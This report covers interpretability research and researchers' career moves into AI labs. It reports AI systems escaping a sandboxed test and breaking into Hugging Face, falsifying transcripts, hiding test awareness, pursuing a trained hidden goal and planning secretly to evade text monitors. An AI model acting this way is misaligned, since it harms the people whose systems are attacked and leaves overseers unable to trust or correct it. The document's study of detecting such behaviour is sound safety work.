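Anthropic kept the more ambitious aim for longer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was then selling. The researchers replaced part of the model with 30 million features and mapped how those features influenced one another on a given prompt. Hanna later helped build an open version of their tools.

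In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" produced "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" directly, without the Texas features, so even this answer had more than one cause.

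The researchers say their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the maps captured only a small part of what the model was doing. An inspector who traced 20 suspicious answers might understand five and be unable to clear or confirm the other 15. The figure is rough because it depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they considered satisfying.

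The case most relevant to safety was a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of those biases, and it began to exploit others too. When someone asked for a list of law schools, for example, it might end its answer by advising them to call the emergency services if they saw a crime. Training also discouraged it from mentioning the biases.

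Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active in one. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the share of law-school answers that mentioned the emergency number from 42% to 6%. The share that told the user to vote, another of the biases, fell from 56% to zero.

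This is good evidence that the features helped cause the behaviour, and that a goal can be active in unrelated conversations. It is weaker evidence that the method would expose an unknown goal, because the researchers knew how the model had been trained. The hidden goal also wasn't the only cause of the model's odd answers. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model said "chocolate", a bias it had been directly trained to show. Features for ordinary cooking, outside the circuit for the hidden goal, contributed most to that answer, but suppressing the bias features alone changed it to "vegetables".

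### Planning before the words appear

Claude also seemed to plan its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before Claude began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

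In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, presented at ICLR 2026, Hanna and Ameisen asked how common this is. Their safety reason for studying it is more direct than the one in Hanna's fellowship proposal. They argue that a model that plans without writing the plan down could pursue a secret goal without being noticed by people who monitor its text.

Their definition is strict. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

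- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Finding the later word with a probe isn't enough to show that a model plans, because its future output can be predictable without planning, as when it counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

The simplest test used unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before writing the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3, an open model family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the other two fell in between.

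In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that promote "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly produced "a", multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not. The intervention also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. These changes had little effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the models' default.

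Rhyming required planning further ahead, and the models did much less of it. The researchers gave them 985 first lines and, at the end of each, suppressed the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models showed forward planning by ending the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The largest normally rhymed successfully about 60% of the time. The rest of the line also changed, but it didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. In a few cases, larger models did prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

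The study is somewhat reassuring about models of this size, since even the largest rarely planned more than a word or two ahead. But planning improved with size, so the study offers little reassurance about the far more capable leading models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may increase the pressure to plan, since a model's earlier words affect the rewards it receives later. They couldn't test more dangerous kinds of planning because the models they could examine weren't capable of them.

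A later study, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), looks for the place in a model's processing where information about a plan is located. It reports that whether such a place forms depends on the model's size and design, even when the model clearly has the information. A monitor that works on one model may therefore check the wrong place in another.

### Audits and incidents in 2026

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test, and Anthropic encountered this problem when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Using the method that turns activations into prose, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't say so. Anyone who read only the model's answers would have trusted those tests too much. The researchers used other methods to confirm the cases they published.

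The team also used the method on a benchmark where AI agents have to work out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them, and they could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. That partly answers the doubt about the hidden-goal study, whose researchers knew what to look for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the system writing the descriptions can report thoughts the model never had. This is a serious problem for a monitor that runs on millions of conversations, but it matters less in an audit, where people have time to check each finding.

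These results are part of a wider change at Anthropic. In December 2026 Lindsey described the team's current work as mainly monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team has also helped investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

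Anthropic has thus followed DeepMind part of the way towards practical aims, although it hasn't dropped the older tools. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June include a new kind of sparse autoencoder that research fellows developed. But researchers keep returning to simple probes. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward, using little enough compute to run while the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

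The most serious incident of the year shows that the practice is still far from routine. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, one of the partners named in InDeep's award notice. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. Henry (2026), who read the reports on the incident for *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found none of these words in OpenAI's 51-page report either.

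Judging by the word count, interpretability seems to have contributed little to the published account, though someone at OpenAI may still have looked inside the model. A more obvious missing safeguard was OpenAI's ordinary monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running. OpenAI said this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Interpretability would have been more useful afterwards, when investigators had to rely on records that the agents had tried to alter, but METR couldn't run the model.

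### What would change people's minds

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case for interpretability in a 2025 essay on its urgency. He hoped for something like a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The company's audits are a step towards that goal. They have found some problems that the model didn't mention, but this is still far from finding most of them, and nobody knows how many they missed.

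*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers a newer source of optimism. In it, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron, the belief that led them to build sparse autoencoders. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable. From preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

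If Cammarata is right, the failure of sparse autoencoders matters less, because researchers can study the neurons directly. He acknowledges that his figure depends on what counts as one job, and he calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. Understanding each neuron also doesn't guarantee understanding how they work together. Hanna found neurons in GPT-2 that could compare two years only in combination.

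A blind trial could move both sides. One team would plant faults in some of a set of advanced models. Two groups of auditors would then have the same time and money to find them, but only one group could look at the models' internals. What matters is the difference:

added value = share of faults found with internals − share found without

Both groups would have to raise equally few false alarms. If the group with access found 18 of 20 faulty models and the other group found 12, the added value would be 0.3, and sceptics would have to explain why developers shouldn't use these methods before every release. If they found 13 and 12, optimists would need a better reason for their confidence than a few striking examples. Anthropic's benchmark is a start, but its auditors were AI agents and the misalignment had been introduced deliberately.

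Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Doubters should therefore give more weight to a case in which researchers used a probe or a circuit to find a dangerous tendency that behavioural tests had missed, and later evidence confirmed it. Optimists should be troubled if a model passed a thorough internal inspection and then did serious harm. Either result would have to come from the most capable models, whose activations outside researchers rarely get to see.

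## Why researchers moved to industry labs

Researchers who moved from Dutch and Belgian universities to AI labs have said little about why. Possible reasons include access to the activations of the most capable models, which the labs own, fear of catastrophe, and higher salaries. Of the three researchers whose moves are best documented, only Tom Lieberum discussed the choice in public beforehand, and he mentioned neither access to models nor pay.

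Some of these moves are to jobs, while others are to fellowships or residencies that last weeks or months and let doctoral students stay enrolled. The team also matters, because a company's safety team works on preventing harm from AI, while its product and general research teams mostly improve models or find uses for them.

| Researcher | University background | Destination | Date | Type of post | Stated reason |
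|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Lieberum | Master's in AI, Amsterdam | DeepMind | September 2022 | Job as research engineer, alignment team | Wanted to work on AI safety; none found for choosing DeepMind |
| Michael Hanna | Doctoral student, ILLC | Redwood Research | January–February 2023 | Residency at a safety organisation | None found |
| Michael Hanna | Doctoral student, ILLC | Anthropic | March–September 2025 | Fellowship in safety research | None found |
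| Thomas Dooms | Doctoral student, Antwerp | MATS | May–August 2024 | Training programme in safety research | None found |
| Thomas Dooms | Doctoral student, Antwerp | Goodfire | Published April 2026 | Unclear; research on genomics | None found |

### Lieberum's question about timelines

According to Lieberum's CV, he arrived in Amsterdam in August 2020 with a physics degree from Aachen and a year of teaching himself computer science. One of his first projects there was to replicate a paper on fairness in AI. In the summer of 2021 he took an introductory course on AI safety run by Effective Altruism Cambridge.

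That August he asked for career advice on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of advanced AI. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* (2021), he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years at about 50%. He had planned to do a doctorate relevant to safety and then become a research scientist at a safety-oriented organisation. He thought that if time was short, becoming an engineer might be better, because it would take much less training than a four- or five-year doctorate.

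He thought the choice between engineering and research depended partly on which job suited him. He enjoyed research more, and worried that other applicants for engineering jobs would be better programmers. He thought it also depended on whether an engineer a year from then would be worth more than a researcher in five or six years, and on which would be more useful just before human-level AI arrived.

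People who replied to *How should my timelines influence my career choice* questioned how the poster had framed the choice. One pointed out that doctoral students can already contribute to safety research, so he wouldn't have to wait five years to be useful. Another advised him to apply to safety organisations and doctoral programmes at the same time, take a job if he got one, and otherwise use the doctorate to improve his skills and try again. A third suggested choosing whatever he was most likely to be exceptionally good at, on the theory that a few people have most of the impact.

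In the discussion, Lieberum leaned towards research. His argument can be written as a sum:

advantage of research = p × S + (1 − p) × M

Here p is the probability that human-level AI comes soon. S is how much more useful a researcher would be than an engineer in that case, and M is the same difference if it comes later. Lieberum thought M was positive but didn't know whether S was positive or negative. If S is about zero on average, a researcher is more useful on average for any p below 1. He called research the safer choice.

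The case for research is weakest if time is short, because, as Lieberum acknowledged, an engineer could start contributing earlier. Suppose research is worth 2 units less than engineering if time is short, and 1 unit more if it is not. Research is then the better choice only if the probability that time is short is below one third. At even odds, engineering would be the better choice for him.

He became a research engineer on DeepMind's alignment team in September 2022, straight after his master's. Short timelines may have decided the matter, but DeepMind may also simply have made him a good offer. The choice turned out to be less stark than he had feared, because by July 2023 he was publishing research on circuits in Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's language models, without a doctorate.

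Lieberum seems to have learned interpretability mostly outside his degree, since his thesis was about reinforcement learning. From January to July 2022, he had a grant to work on a software library for mechanistic interpretability from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported the Existential Risk Observatory. He can't have entered the field through Amsterdam's student safety group, because Bereska and his colleagues founded it a year after Lieberum left.

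There is good evidence that concern about AI influenced Lieberum's career. A year before he started the job, when he still expected to do a doctorate, he said he wanted to work on safety. But the same concern can be a reason to avoid AI companies. In an exchange that touched on whether OpenAI was bad for the world, he wrote that the answer depended on whether one believed in parts of a lab's mission, such as interpreting large models, and how one weighed that against any "marginal increase in race dynamics", meaning pressure on companies to develop AI faster. He said he didn't have a strong view yet, and his later decision to join a lab doesn't show how he resolved the question.

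Lieberum's undated Alignment Forum profile still describes him as a research engineer at DeepMind. The latest dated item on his list of posts is the March 2025 report on the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders.

### Hanna's fellowships

Hanna has worked with several AI organisations without leaving the ILLC. According to his CV, he began his doctorate in September 2022 and expects to finish around March 2027. ELLIS's page on him describes the project as a study of language models "through the lens of cognition and linguistics" that examines whether they process language as people do.

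Within four months of starting his doctorate, Hanna was at Redwood Research in California, learning the methods he used in the "greater than" study. In 2024, an OpenAI fellowship gave him a stipend and research money. He spent March to September 2025 in Berkeley as an Anthropic fellow, and in October he announced that he had received a Google PhD Fellowship. Three of the largest AI developers had supported him within about 18 months, and none required him to give up his doctorate.

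Anthropic says its fellowships fund work on some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions". More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. Fellows can have other reasons for joining. In his announcement, Hanna said only where he would be and until when. He said more about the OpenAI grant, which he was excited to use to understand how the abilities of larger models differ from those of smaller ones. That question would interest a cognitive scientist as much as someone worried about what the next model will be able to do.

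Hanna comes closest to mentioning resources in the research proposal he wrote during the Anthropic fellowship, where he notes that training sparse autoencoders is so expensive and technically difficult that most researchers can't do it even for small models. He presents this as a problem for the whole field, which free software and ready-trained autoencoders could ease, rather than as his reason for going to a company with plenty of computing power. He also planned to connect the software to a computing cluster that researchers can use for free.

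Access to Anthropic's closed models is an even less convincing explanation for his published work, because the circuit-tracer library is for open models, which he could have studied in Amsterdam. He couldn't easily have had daily contact there, though, with Ameisen and Lindsey, who had developed the method at Anthropic and supervised him. He thanks them on his website but doesn't say that he applied in order to work with them.

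His talks suggest he is comfortable in several research communities. He presented the "greater than" circuit to DeepMind's interpretability team in November 2023 and spoke at the Dutch AI Safety Retreat in December 2024. In March 2025, the month he started at Anthropic, he gave a talk at Radboud University on what mechanistic interpretability offers neuroscience. His latest news item, from January 2026, is about the planning study with Ameisen, and his website still lists him as a doctoral student at the ILLC.

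### Dooms and Goodfire

Dooms began his doctorate in Antwerp in November 2023. The following summer he spent four months in MATS, in a group led by Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, where he worked on the paper about bilinear layers. His next documented work with people outside the universities was on DNA.

In April 2026, Goodfire published two pieces of genomics research that Dooms co-wrote. He is the first of three authors on *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* and the second of 13 on *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, which came out of a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

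Both use neural networks trained on DNA, which produce a list of activations for each position in a sequence. To predict something about a whole gene, researchers have to combine thousands of these lists into one, usually by averaging them. Averaging hides whether two features occurred in the same place, which can matter a great deal. For example, some proteins attach to a strand of RNA only if a particular sequence sits inside a loop.

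Suppose one feature detects the sequence and another detects the loop, and that each strand has just two positions:

| | First position (sequence, loop) | Second position (sequence, loop) | Average of each feature | Average of sequence × loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strand A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½ |
| Strand B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |

The protein can attach only to strand A. The ordinary averages are the same for both strands, but the average product tells them apart. Dooms and his co-authors calculate these products for all pairs of features at once:

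C = XᵀX / T

X has one row of activations for each position, and T is the number of positions. Because C would be far too large for a real network, they first train a smaller set of combined features. In a small test, this improved predictions of 39 biological signals by 52.9% over averaging, on a measure of how much of the variation the predictions explain. The second study used the method to judge whether genetic variants cause disease. On 839,000 variants it scored 0.997, where 1 is perfect. Goodfire cautions that experiments still need to confirm the predictions.

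Bilinear layers also work with products of pairs of features, so the mathematics is close to what Dooms was already doing in Antwerp. But this research has a new purpose, which is to help doctors and biologists, and it has no direct connection with dangerous AI or with language. Someone can evidently complete a training programme for AI safety researchers and then use the same skills for something else.

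Neither publication states Dooms's exact role at Goodfire. Goodfire has offered a three-month fellowship in which each fellow works with a senior researcher, and Michael Pearce and Nick Wang, his co-authors on the first piece, were among those leading its work on scientific discovery. He may therefore have been a fellow, but Goodfire's description of the programme doesn't name him, and he could also have been an intern, an employee or an outside collaborator. A month later, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026) gave the University of Antwerp as his only affiliation. He was therefore more likely to still be a doctoral student than to have left for a permanent job.

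Dooms already knew people at the company. He had worked with Pearce on bilinear layers, and Sharkey, his former mentor, is now a principal investigator there, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. These contacts may have led to the collaboration, but Dooms hasn't said why he joined it.

His comments concern interpretability in general. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) opened their slides at a Flemish research day in May with the claim that building safe neural networks requires understanding how they work inside. This gives safety more prominence than Dooms does on his website, where he writes about trustworthy and useful models. But "safe" could refer to preventing a medical system's mistakes as easily as to preventing a system from escaping human control.

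### Language technology and university careers

Some Amsterdam researchers entered industry through language technology, without going through a safety programme. Dieuwke Hupkes is one of hundreds of authors credited on Meta's Llama 3 paper, which Dooms and colleagues cite. Llama 3 is a family of general-purpose language models, so she contributed to developing AI, whatever her role. The credit doesn't show why she did the work or where she works now.

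Researchers also return to universities, as Ana Lucic did. She has a doctorate in explainable machine learning from the University of Amsterdam and worked as a researcher at Microsoft Research Amsterdam and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. According to CLC Lab, she is now an assistant professor at the university, in a post shared between the ILLC and the Informatics Institute. The lab doesn't say when or why she returned.

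Others have stayed in universities. Jaap Jumelet went from his doctorate at the ILLC to a postdoctoral position in Groningen. Gabriele Sarti went from Groningen to Northeastern University, where he works on tools for studying the most advanced language models. His case shows that researchers can work on such models without joining a company, although a university can offer access only to models whose developers allow it.

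None of the three researchers in the table mentions pay, but CVs and fellowship announcements are weak evidence on this point, since people seldom use them to say that they wanted more money. Other people's motives are hard to judge even for those who know the field. When someone asked why the main researchers on an earlier interpretability project had stopped working on it, Lieberum suggested slow progress or the appeal of Anthropic's mission, but said he could "only speculate".

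### Why a few cases can't show a trend

People who join well-known labs are easier to find than people who don't, because they publish on company websites and the companies announce their fellowships. If 10 of 100 graduates join AI labs, and a search finds 80% of them but only 10% of the other 90, it turns up 8 people in labs and 9 elsewhere. Nearly half of the graduates found then work in labs, although the true share is 10%.

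CLC Lab's list of former members is the closest thing to a complete record for one group, and it gives a different impression from the table. It names 19 people and gives a later university, institute or employer for ten of them, none of whom was at an AI lab. Seven were at universities or research institutes, and the other three were data scientists at a bank, a data consultancy and a software company.

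But the list is partly out of date, and the gaps may not be random. It gives no destination for Hupkes, or for Samira Abnar, who compared language models with brain scans. Adding what is known about Hupkes, Jumelet and Tom Lentz, who is still at the ILLC, makes four people in industry, nine in research and six unknown. The share who went into industry of any kind could be anywhere from 4 in 19 (21%) to 10 in 19 (53%), even if everyone listed at a university stayed there.

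Showing a trend also requires comparable figures from different years. If one of five graduates had joined a lab in 2020 and three of fifteen in 2026, the number would have tripled but the share would still be 20%. InDeep can't yet provide such figures because Sarti was the first of its doctoral students to finish.

A full list would need to start from the universities' records of completed degrees, because a search that starts from the labs finds only the people who went there. It should include master's graduates, or it would miss Lieberum. For each person, it would give the year, the first post, the kind of team, whether the post was temporary, and where the person was a few years later. Affiliations on papers can't replace this information. The circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues lists Hanna under the ILLC and Mateusz Piotrowski under Anthropic, although both were fellows at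 Anthropic. A count based on fellowship listings would have similar problems. The MATS page for the bilinear paper by Pearce and colleagues names two authors as MATS fellows, but not Dooms.

The list would also need a comparison group, such as other machine learning graduates from the same universities. If 30% of each group joined AI labs, the figure for interpretability graduates would mean little. A higher share among interpretability graduates would suggest that labs particularly want their skills, or that people who want to work in labs choose this subject.

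Even a complete list wouldn't explain why anyone moved. To learn that, someone would have to ask students before they graduate and ask them later which offers they turned down. Lieberum's question is unusually good evidence because he wrote it a year before he took the job, when he had no decision to justify.
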